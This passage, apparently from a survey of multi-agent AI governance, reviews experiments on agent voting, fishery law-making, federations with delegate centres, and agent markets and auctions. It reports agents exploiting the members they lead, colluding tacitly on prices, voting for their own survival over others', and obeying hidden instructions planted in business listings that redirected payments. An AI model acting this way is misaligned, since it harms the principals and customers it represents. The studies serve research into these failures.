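Elaborate voting rules seem to help only a little so far. Zhao and colleagues had groups of ten agents rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4, now an old model, a randomly chosen ballot was right on 75.6% of questions in a general-knowledge test. Plurality voting raised this to 82.5%, and five rules more complicated than plurality each scored 81.9%. With several other models, voting added less than one percentage point.

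This study doesn't show that rules based on pairwise majorities are generally more accurate than plurality, although AgentCity cites it for that view. Plurality was also surprisingly robust when some agents voted at random, and most of the rules stayed accurate until about four of the ten agents were unreliable. But random voters are much less dangerous than a coordinated bloc, and the study's questions had correct answers, unlike a dispute over shares. The better argument for ranked ballots is that they show which options a group dislikes, as in the pool example.

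A reasonable voting rule can fail because of how agents fill in their ballots. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways for three agents to settle on an answer. Approval voting, in which an agent can support as many answers as it likes, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved everything. AgentCity's requirement to rank every option should prevent this.

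Kaesberg and colleagues also found that voting beat consensus by 13.2% on reasoning tasks, while consensus did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. Voting's advantage on reasoning tasks came almost entirely from two of the three datasets. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but the agents could not start voting until the third round, which accounts for much of the gap.

These experiments mainly used a small model, with 8 billion parameters. *L-MAD* (2026) found that the best method for legal reasoning depends on model size. Small models did better when they voted, because discussion led them to adopt the first or dominant answer even when it was wrong. Models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when they had to reach consensus. A legislature of strong agents may therefore gain more from debate than the older experiments suggest.

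Agents can also elect a leader instead of voting on each law. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), candidates drafted policies for managing a shared resource, and the agents elected one candidate by plurality vote. They most often elected candidates who cared about the group's total reward. The leader could steer the discussion, but each agent still decided how much to take.

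### Five agents write laws for a fishery

Rehm tested binding laws in his simulation GovSim-SelfGovern, which extends the 2024 GovSim test. Agents in the original test could talk but not pass laws. In Rehm's version, five agents fish one lake for up to 12 rounds. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. It can cover a shortfall from its savings, but if they run out, it starves and leaves permanently.

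After each harvest, the agents hold a discussion and may propose laws, which they write as short Python programs. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury or the membership of the group. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery and returns invalid ones for repair. Voters then see a summary and a preview of the law's effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

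Rehm varied how much the lake could provide. The five agents together need 35 units per round.

| Condition | Sustainable catch | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 throughout | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5, but averages 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

"Survival" means that the group reached the last round and nobody starved. Exiled agents do not count as starved. Each figure covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models. Under abundance, laws increased the number of surviving runs from 21 to 30, but the increase is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Under fatal scarcity, laws increased the number by one.

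The agents wrote laws that could have saved the group. At its lowest, the lake could feed only four agents, so the whole group could not survive without savings. Across all three conditions, the agents made 2,171 proposals and passed 531. They passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits and 23.4% of welfare measures. Bills to exile an agent named in the preview made up 16.9% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these bills passed.

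Rehm concludes that voting was the bottleneck, since the agents had no trouble drafting such laws. But many of the bills were badly designed. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed at least two agents at once, more than was needed to keep the lake healthy. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and that run was the only one in which the group survived.

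When a single agent could enact any valid law without a vote, survival under fatal scarcity rose to 15.0%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Giving the agents more time to reason raised survival to 27.5%, but all eleven successful runs relied on exile. Starting with 100 units in the treasury also raised survival to 27.5%, and ten of those eleven successes kept all five agents because the agents passed laws to share out the reserve. A reserve looks like the better remedy where a group can set one aside.

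### How the ballot shaped the vote

Rehm then took one exile law from an earlier run and changed when it would take effect and whether voters could see who would be exiled. The table shows how often agents approved the law.

| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 8% | 15% |
| Removal in a later round | 33% | 55% |

Buchanan and Tullock would expect some of this, since people accept a harsh rule more easily when they don't know whom it will harm. But hiding the name made only a small difference when the removal was immediate, and delaying the removal had a larger effect. Two-thirds of the agents who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they hadn't simply missed what the law would do.

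One added sentence could change votes even more. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. This rose to 91% when the prompt mentioned a duty to the community and fell to 2.5% when it included an instruction to follow their own interest. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points with a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points with a note that the removed agent would not survive.

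These results make AgentCity's trust in its clerks look risky. A clerk that prepares the evidence or summarises a bill could change the outcome without altering a vote or breaking a rule. The constitution should at least fix the format of the ballot and let any member attach its own account of who stands to lose.

### Whether agents or people should write the rules

Agents know things about their own situation that a distant rule-writer doesn't. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested how much this matters. Groups of six agents either wrote their own rules by majority vote or received rules that an automated search had found in advance. The search used a language model to generate many sets of rules, tried them out and kept the best. Each group earned points for productivity and survival and lost points for harm, with a highest possible score of about 0.60.

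In one game, agents could keep their tokens or put them in a common fund, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. The imported rules were to contribute everything and to pay to punish agents who didn't. Groups with these rules scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own and 0.336 for groups with no rules.

The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. The imported rules, which had scored best before the change, still required full contributions and now scored worst, at 0.477, against 0.536 for self-written rules and 0.513 for no rules. The agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and adjust.

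In 30 runs, the agents that governed themselves never proposed a rule that members should pay to punish one another. They wrote a 5% penalty for low contributions, but they tended to say what should happen without settling how to enforce it. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. Self-governing agents adopted few harsh sanctions in both this experiment and Rehm's, but Rehm's agents often proposed exile, so the reluctance may depend on the powers the software offers and on how desperate the group is.

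There is much less evidence on rules written by people. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito et al., 2026) used a similar scoring system for agents that gathered resources on a grid. A human-designed constitution scored 0.249, one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt scored 0.332, and one found by automated search scored 0.556. The human-designed constitution contained only general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, whereas the search had 30 rounds of trial and error and arrived at specific instructions, such as depositing resources at once. These results are good evidence for writing specific rules and testing them, but they provide little evidence of how well a person would do with the same chance to test and revise.

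Another argument for agent-written law is that agents may obey rules they helped to make, as people seemed to in Ostrom's experiments. AgentCity's planned experiment would not settle whether agents do, because it compares software-enforced contracts with rules in prompts. If agents complied more under the contracts, the reason could be enforcement rather than who wrote them.

On balance, the evidence favours letting agents write the operational rules, where local knowledge matters and mistakes are easy to reverse. People should keep control of membership, voting rights, serious penalties and amendments. One sentence in an agent's prompt can change its vote on these matters, so whoever writes the prompt would have the real power. Niranjani and colleagues propose a compromise in which agents start with tested rules and amend them as conditions change, but nobody has tried it yet.

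### A constitution for the shared pool

In the shared-pool case, people from the six firms would write the constitution. Besides one vote per firm and a cap on penalties, it could guarantee each firm a minimum share and require five of the six firms to approve any amendment. Within those limits, the agents could propose quota schedules each month, and the scheduler would test each one on the previous month's jobs. The ballot would show what every firm would have gained or lost under each schedule. The firms would rank the schedules, with a tie-break fixed in advance because six votes can split evenly. The scheduler would then apply the winning schedule, and people from firms not involved in a dispute would hear appeals. The firms should agree on how to ration a shortage before one occurs, and keep some computing time in reserve. They should also keep debates short, because the computing time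 for speeches would come out of the pool. If all thirty agents spoke in each of three rounds, one law would take 90 speeches.

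## Federations: delegation, membership and exit

The six firms in the shared pool could adopt a constitution like this one and still run their own agents as they like. They would then form a federation in the political sense, a union that divides power between its levels. In the older computing sense, a federation is defined by who talks to whom, and each firm's agents would speak through one delegate. Horling and Lesser note that computer scientists modelled this version on federal government, since members give up some autonomy in both.

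### One delegate or two levels of power

A delegate can do several jobs for its group. A broker accepts a task from outside, splits it up and gives the parts to members. A translator lets agents work together without a common language, which helps connect older software. An embassy agent can refuse requests from outsiders. Horling and Lesser also describe MetaMorph, a factory system in which a delegate could introduce two agents and then withdraw. Its withdrawal removes a bottleneck, but the two agents then have to deal with each other directly.

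Systems run by several organisations look more like political federations. Reid and colleagues divide what the members share into two layers, an agreement that covers their obligations, who pays for damage and how to settle disputes, and infrastructure that provides message formats, identity checks and monitoring. They compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because both countries follow a common international framework. The open-source agent project OpenClaw already works somewhat like this. Contributors run their own coding agents, while a common licence, a contribution agreement and the maintainers' review govern what enters the shared code.

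The two meanings often apply to the same system, because a union of many agents is easier to run if each group sends one delegate. The delegate then has power over the agents it speaks for, and may use that power for its own benefit. The members' main protection is exit, which means leaving to join another group or to become independent.

### The smallest group worth joining

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, worked out when the threat of exit can keep a delegate honest. In their model, each agent either works alone or joins a group in which one agent, the centre, makes the decisions. The model does not specify the task, so the group's shared cost could be for a licence, a monitoring system or administration.

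| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| m | Members of a group, including its centre | Varies |
| κ | Cost of running a group for one round, whatever its size | 1 |
| ℓ | What a delegating member loses each round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| d | What the centre takes each round from a member it exploits | 0.4 |
| L | Rounds in a term, during which nobody can leave | 5 |
| δ | Probability that the game continues after each round | 0.99 |
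| α | Probability that an exploited member notices and leaves when the term ends | 1 |

An agent working alone pays the whole cost κ. In an honest group, an ordinary member pays an equal share of the cost, κ/m, and also loses ℓ. Joining is worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, which rearranges to:

m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ)

With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has three members. The ordinary member would lose 1.1 a round in a pair, which is worse than working alone, and about 0.93 in a group of three. If an agent loses at least as much by giving up control as by running a group alone (ℓ ≥ κ), no group is worth joining for the savings.

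### The largest group that exit keeps honest

Now suppose the centre starts to exploit one member at the beginning of a term. It takes d in every round that the game reaches, so its expected gain is d(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)), or d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). With the values above, this is 1.96.

If the member leaves, the remaining m − 1 members share the cost. The centre's own share rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. This loss happens with probability α and begins only if the game survives the L rounds of the term, so its expected total is αδ^L × κ/(m(m − 1)) ÷ (1 − δ). The centre has no reason to exploit anyone if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling 1 − δ from both sides gives:

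m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

The right-hand side is about 48.5, so a group of seven passes (7 × 6 = 42) but a group of eight fails (8 × 7 = 56). The centre would gain 1.96 by exploiting a member. It would lose 2.26 when that member left a group of seven, but only 1.70 in a group of eight.

Members care about the total saving from sharing the cost, which grows with the group, while the centre cares about how much it saves by keeping one more member, which shrinks as the group grows. A large group is therefore attractive to join, but its centre loses little when a member leaves.

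Thirty agents in groups of three to seven need at least five centres (30/7, rounded up) and can have at most ten (30/3). A single centre would use the fewest resources, but individual agents could not keep it honest by leaving. This result shows that a suitable division exists, but not whether agents will find it.

The upper limit depends heavily on how easily members can leave. It rises to 16 with terms of one round and falls to three with terms of 20 rounds. It falls to five if only half of exploited members notice and leave. If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the limit is two, and in that case no group is both worth joining and honest.

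### Groups that grew, cheated and broke up

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations with thirty agents each, all using GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. Each run lasted 20 terms ("epochs" in the paper) of five rounds. In half the runs, one randomly chosen agent began as the centre of all thirty. In the other half, every agent began alone, and agents could volunteer to lead or choose whether to join the first centre. Between terms, exploited members had to leave, and other members could choose to stay or leave. Free agents could found a new group, join an existing one or work alone.

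Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted a term as polycentric if at least two groups each had three to seven members. Of the 200 terms, 117 were polycentric, including at least one in every run.

| Result | One centre at the start | All independent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric terms | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
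| Centres' share of the gains from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that ordinary members were worse off in total than if they had all worked alone. This happened in four of the five runs that began with one centre. The groups saved money, but the centres took slightly more than the total savings. When the agents started out independent, ordinary members were better off in all five runs, although they kept only 8.1% of the gains.

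The groups never became stable. They grew past seven members, in some cases to 14, then lost members to exploitation and formed again around old or new centres. The label "polycentric" is also applied generously. It depends only on group size, so a term with two small groups counts as polycentric even if both centres exploit everyone.

Joining a large group could still be a reasonable gamble. In a group of 14, the centre could exploit a member in up to 82% of rounds before the member would have done better working alone, compared with 17% in a group of three. Agents also could not see how a centre had treated others, so newcomers had no warning.

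The instructions probably encouraged exploitation, because they gave each agent the goal of maximising its own payoff and used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. Agents working for real firms would usually have other instructions, and might behave better if they understood that they were taking something from the agents they represented. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how exit works among self-interested agents than of how often a deployed agent would cheat.

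### Why leaving did not deter the centres

Every exploited member in the simulations left, which gave exit the best possible chance of deterring exploitation. Centres exploited members anyway because members who left could be replaced, which the formula assumes does not happen. New members could join, and a former member had a 50% chance of regaining the right to rejoin each time it came to choose a group.

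The assumption matters because if a replacement arrives after one term, the centre bears the higher cost for only five rounds. The condition for honesty becomes m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L/d, and its right-hand side falls from 48.5 to about 2.4. Only a pair meets this condition, and a pair is too small to be worth joining. With these values, a centre that expects to fill an empty place within one term therefore has a reason to cheat in every group worth joining.

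The larger model, GPT-6 Sol, seemed to recognise this more often. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed it the situations the Luna agents had faced and compared the two models' choices. The models volunteered to lead at similar rates, Luna in 96.53% of cases and Sol in 99.17%. But as a centre, Sol began to exploit at least one more member in 41.80% of 1,988 situations, compared with 31.79% for Luna. Even in groups of three to seven, where the formula predicts honesty, the figures were 31.46% for Sol and 20.76% for Luna.

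In 440 of these situations, Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not. In explaining their choices, Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs that would follow when members left, while Sol more often wrote that returning or new members would make up the loss. A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its choice, and Sol only answered questions about Luna's runs, so it never faced the consequences of its choices. Still, agents that reason better seem unlikely to be more deterred by a weak threat.

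Exit would be a much stronger deterrent if all members left for good whenever the centre exploited any of them. With the same values and no replacements, the largest honest group would rise from seven members to 48, because even a centre that exploited everyone would lose more than it gained. Members would need to know how the centre treats the others, but in the simulations each could see only its own treatment.

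Having many centres also does little for members if the centres all behave alike, because a member that leaves one exploitative centre for another gains nothing. Centres built on the same model may respond to the same incentives in the same way. Luna and Sol disagreed about whether to exploit in roughly a third of the matched situations, so the choice of model clearly affects how a centre behaves. But the study did not test whether centres that share a model make the same decisions at the same time. A federation that relies on competition between centres should therefore check which models they run on, as well as how many there are.

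### Agents that stay, and leaders that stay

The simulations forced exploited members out, but agents that can choose might stay. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into small groups with arbitrary names and had them share points for ten rounds. The agents came to favour their own group, mainly because they had seen its members favour one another. When Chen offered them a free move to a richer group, they did not leave on their own initiative, but many agents on weaker models accepted if the richer group invited them first.

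This result bears only indirectly on exploitation, because staying in a poorer group differs from staying with a leader that cheats. But it is a reason to doubt that α is close to 1 when leaving is voluntary. If a quarter of exploited members notice and leave, the largest honest group in the model has four members. The response to invitations is also a concern, since a centre that exploits its members could recruit replacements for those who leave.

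Another option is to stay and vote the leader out, but agents rarely do this. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Weller and colleagues (2026) held repeated elections for a manager. When all the agents ran on the same model, the first manager won every later election. In groups with mixed models, the manager changed in only 4 of 48 elections. The incumbent won with the largest single share of the vote, while other agents split their votes among several challengers. A yes-or-no vote on whether to keep the delegate would avoid this vote-splitting, though nobody has shown that agents would use it well.

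Federations also need a way to remove members. In Rehm's fishery, agents accepted their own removal in only 4% of votes when fish were plentiful, and agents on seven of the eight models favoured their own survival over another agent's. Telling agents that the removed member would leave unharmed had little effect on their votes to remove someone else. A federation should probably write down its grounds for expulsion in advance and let someone outside the dispute apply them.

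### The case for several centres

The idea of polycentric governance dates from a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren on how American metropolitan areas provide public services. A federation is one way to build a polycentric system, with a common body above the local ones. Independent groups can also form a polycentric system without a common body if they deal with each other directly.

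*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives two main arguments for this kind of order. The first is that several bodies can try different rules at once, each suited to local conditions, so a group finds workable rules sooner than if it tested them one at a time. The second is that anyone who wants to control the whole system has to win over several bodies that can refuse.

His examples are human institutions. Lobster fishers in Maine belong to "harbour gangs", which defend local territories by warning offenders, then interfering with their traps, and eventually shutting them out. The gangs operate under state regulations and advisory councils. Their territories suit local conditions, including how little lobsters move. ICANN, at the other extreme of scale, has coordinated the internet's domain names since 1998. It divides influence among governments, companies, civil society and technical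 experts. When the US government gave up its oversight role in 2016, these groups added new ways to hold ICANN to account, including powers to remove its board.

Vetoes protect against capture less than they first seem to. Several vetoes make the whole system hard to control, but each small body may be easy to capture and can then use its veto to block a reform that everyone else wants. If an amendment needs approval from five of the pool's six firms, for instance, any two can block it. A federation should therefore use vetoes mainly for changes to the constitution and exempt routine decisions from them.

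There is little direct evidence that any of this holds for AI agents. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have often studied polycentric systems in water and marine management. An essay from UC Davis warns against assuming that such systems are good and recommends asking which structures work in which conditions. The Delegation Dilemma simulations support that caution, since they produced many separate centres but also a lot of exploitation.

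### What several centres cost

Harré lists the costs of monitoring agents, enforcing rules, coordinating, and updating the rules. Each centre needs its own administration, so it has to pay at least some of these costs itself. The values from The Delegation Dilemma give a rough idea of the trade-off for thirty agents. Exploitation moves money from members to centres, so it does not change these totals.

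| Arrangement | Cost of running the groups | Members' loss of control | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty independent agents | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ten groups of three | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Five groups of six | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| One group of thirty | 1 | 17.4 | 18.4 |

With these numbers, five small groups cost about 9% more in total than one large one, a fairly small increase if it keeps the centres accountable. The result would change if members lost less by giving up control, because the cost of running each group would then make up most of the total. Duplication also has some value. An explainer from SESYNC, an American environmental research centre, lists overlapping functions among the features that make governance less likely to fail, but adds that polycentric systems need adequate time, resources and clear communication.

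An agent's mistake is harder to undo when it involves another organisation. Reid and colleagues describe a buying agent with permission to spend $20,000. Its owner corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation, but the agent checked its permission only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, the owner could cancel the order. Here the seller is another organisation that may already have acted on the deal, so the owner has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. A final check before the purchase, or a cooling-off period, would have prevented the problem.

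Investigators also can't combine the organisations' separate logs into one account unless the organisations share a way to identify agents. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant sign its part of the record. A signature makes later changes detectable and commits the signer to its version of events, but it doesn't prove that the version is true. Organisations can also use the same word differently. For example, one firm might fill in a "deadline" field with the day work must finish, while another fills it in with the day work must start.

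Without a common body, no one can make every group stop when a fault spreads between them. Reid and colleagues point out that there is also no reliable way to tell everyone that an agent's credentials are no longer valid. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk, but they are inconvenient for agents that run for a long time.

### A federation for the shared pool

The pool could use both kinds of federation. Each firm would appoint one delegate to speak for its five agents, which would cut three rounds of debate from 90 speeches to 18. The firm owns all five agents and can replace the delegate at any time, so exploitation inside the firm is a minor concern. Each firm would decide which of its own jobs run first. The common body would set the quotas, run the meter and decide which firms can join.

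The larger risk is the operator of the common body. Suppose one of the six firms runs the scheduler and shares its cost equally with the others. Suppose also that the values from The Delegation Dilemma apply, with one round per month. Six members are within the limit of seven, so the threat of losing a firm is just enough to keep the operator honest. The threat is still enough if firms are committed for terms of up to seven months, but not if the terms last eight. It also fails if an exploited firm has only an even chance of noticing and leaving, so the firms need a meter they can check. They would have to estimate the real costs and the possible gains from cheating before relying on these figures.

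A waiting list of other firms would weaken a firm's threat to leave, because the operator could replace any firm that left. The pool could let the remaining members, not the operator, decide whether to admit a replacement. Before voting, they should see why the previous firm left and what the meter recorded. The departing firm's complaint would then still have some effect.

A member can also use the threat of leaving as blackmail. If six firms share the cost equally, one firm's departure raises the others' payments by 20%. But if one firm pays half, its departure doubles what the others pay, and it could threaten to leave whenever it wanted a larger quota. Equal payments, or at least a cap on any one firm's share, would limit that power.

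The firms could instead form two pools of three, so that a dissatisfied firm had another to join. But if one firm moved, the pool it left would have two members, which on the same values is too few to be worth running. The firms would also pay for two meters, and one pool could sit idle while the other was full. A single pool with short terms looks better for six firms, but two or more pools become more attractive as membership grows.

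The agreement would still have to cover jobs that involve more than one firm. If one firm's agent asks another firm's agent to run an analysis, each firm may claim that the computing time should be charged to the other. The scheduler could charge the firm whose agent submits the job, unless the other firm's delegate has accepted the charge in advance.

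## Markets: prices, auctions and contracts

A scheduler that charges firms for computing time could also let them bid for it, so no delegate would have to judge whose job matters most. In a market, someone announces a task or a resource, agents bid, a rule picks the winner, and the winner pays or earns the agreed amount.

Agents can already complete most steps of such a trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists protocols that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it and identify itself, but none for deciding who gets the resource when many agents want it. An auction is one way to decide.

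### How a contract net hands out work

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers in a network could share work without a central scheduler. A computer with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline. Idle computers rank the announcements and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the winner, which becomes the contractor. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself.

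Smith's example was a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic. The managers had processing power but no sensors, so they asked sensor stations in their area to bid. Each station bid to the nearest manager, because nearby communication was easier, and sent its position and a list of its sensors. The managers then picked a set of stations that covered the area with a good mix of sensors. Neither side had to know the criteria the other used to choose.

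This design had no payment. The bids described what each computer could do, and the computers had no reason to lie because they were all solving one problem together. Agents with different owners may have a reason to lie. If one firm's agent announced a job, another firm's agent could pretend to be busy, or claim a skill it lacked to win the work. Payment gives an owner a reason to accept other people's jobs, but it doesn't make the claims in a bid true, so the manager still has to check the work.

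### What a price conveys

Suppose a block of time in the shared pool usually sells for 4 credits, and on the last Thursday of the month the price reaches 9. A firm whose job isn't urgent will see the price and wait. It doesn't need to know that two other firms have a deadline on Friday, so those firms can keep their plans private. A planner would have to collect this information from thirty agents, each of which could exaggerate its need without penalty, whereas an agent that exaggerates in a bid may have to spend more credits.

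Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the same case on a larger scale in the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*. They argue that a large set of preferences can easily be too much for any single coordinator to weigh, whereas prices can form from many separate bids.

A price also leaves out a lot of information. Smith doubted that one number could rank tasks, because computers may disagree about what is important and importance may have several dimensions. A bid of 9 credits could come from a firm that is fixing a security hole or from one that has credits to spare.

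### One block of time and three bidders

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If firms A, B and C value a block of pool time at 12, 9 and 7 credits and each bids its true value, A wins, pays 9 and gains 3.

No firm could do better by changing only its own bid, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price, which its rivals' bids set. If A bid 8 to save money, it would lose a block it could have bought for 9. If B bid 13, it would win but pay 12 for something worth 9 to it. In general, bidding above your value changes the result only when you end up paying more than the block is worth to you, and bidding below it only when you miss a block you would have been glad to buy. This suits software agents because they don't have to guess what the others will bid.

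The argument assumes that each firm bids independently. Suppose A persuades B to stay out. A still wins but now pays C's bid of 7, so its gain rises from 3 to 5 and the pool loses 2 credits. A can share those 2 credits with B, which would otherwise get nothing. B has no reason to betray the deal, because A can keep its bid at 12 and B would have to pay 12 to win.

If the winner paid its own bid instead, the deal would be less stable. To save anything, A would have to lower its bid to just above 7, and B could then break its promise, bid slightly more and gain almost 2. A would have to pay B nearly everything it saved to keep it out. But bidders in this kind of auction have to guess how far below their value to bid, instead of simply bidding their value. A reserve price, below which the pool won't sell, also limits the pool's losses from collusion. With a reserve of 8, A pays 8 even if both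 rivals stay out, but the block goes unsold if nobody values it at 8 or more.

If the pool returned the payments to the six firms in equal shares, honest bidding would no longer be B's best choice. B would receive a sixth of any increase in the price, so it could gain by bidding above 9 to push up A's payment.

### Equal credits in a designed economy

An auction in ordinary money favours whoever has the most of it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for things like computing power, access to data and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed judging such an auction by an envy test, which it passes if nobody afterwards prefers another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

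In the pool, each firm might get 100 credits a month. A credit spent on Monday is not available on Friday, so a firm's best bid depends on what it will need later and what time will cost then. An agent that plans well will get more out of the same 100 credits. Tomašev and colleagues, who offer a framework but no experiments, acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better, which would undo some of the fairness equal credits are supposed to provide.

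Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies in two ways. An economy can be emergent, forming as people and companies adopt agents, or intentional, with rules designed in advance. It can also be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other. A private currency with controlled exchange would make an economy less permeable. They expect that without deliberate effort the agent economy will be emergent and highly permeable, because no company or government can seal it off alone. They also accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to buy real things for people.

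### Agents that shop for customers

Agents can complete ordinary purchases, but they are poor at comparing offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for businesses, message the businesses' agents and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer got value from a purchase only if it included every item and amenity requested, and that value was twice the average price of the items.

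When the software gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. They did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the leading commercial models still beat a shopper that always took the cheapest matching menu without checking amenities.

Customers did worse when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

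The agents also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived. They chose it in 60% to 100% of cases, and in many tests they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, though it was about 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. Businesses in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better offers. Smith's protocol let a manager award a contract as soon as a satisfactory bid came in, which did little harm among computers with a common goal. In a competitive market, the platform could hold all proposals until a deadline and release them together in random order.

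Dishonest businesses could exploit some agents. The researchers added fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often redirected every payment from agents on GPT-4o and two small open models. These models are now old, and newer ones may compare offers better, but a market that admits any agent will still contain some weak ones.

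### A week of trading for real people

A field trial gives more direct evidence on whether a stronger model gets a better deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

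Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market without carrying out their deals. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when the seller had Opus and $38 when the seller had Haiku. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

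The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced, against 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

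This was a friendly market of colleagues with small sums at stake, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Gaps could be larger between competing companies. The result also supports using auctions instead of haggling. A weaker agent is at less of a disadvantage in an auction where the best bid is an honest one, provided it knows what the item is worth to its principal. The agents sometimes didn't know this. For example, one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

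Besides prices, it is useful to check whether agents' claims are true and how trade is spread among sellers. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test built around a second-hand market run by agents, compares their claims with records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and whether the agent has already promised it to someone else. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used agents to repeat an earlier experiment with people, and found that more agents took part than people had, but trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers.

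### High prices without an agreement

The bidders in the auction example had to make a deal, but sellers can also collude tacitly, keeping prices high by watching and responding to each other without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language-model agents do this quickly. Two agents, instructed to maximise long-run profit, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, the level at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price.

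Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Agents told not to do anything that would undermine profitability earned profits close to a monopolist's. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price than it had the first time. Concern about price wars therefore seems to be one cause of the high prices, though perhaps not the only one. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, and the researchers found similar behaviour in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Sealed bids make a bidding ring less stable, but they don't guarantee competition when the same agents meet every month.

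Companies could make tacit collusion worse through ordinary efforts to make their agents more profitable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose prompts were repeatedly revised to increase profit. Their collusion became more stable and carried over to markets they had not seen before.

### Which markets collude

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much collusion depends on the sellers being alike. They instructed the patient agents, but not the short-sighted ones, to maximise profit over a long period.

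| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
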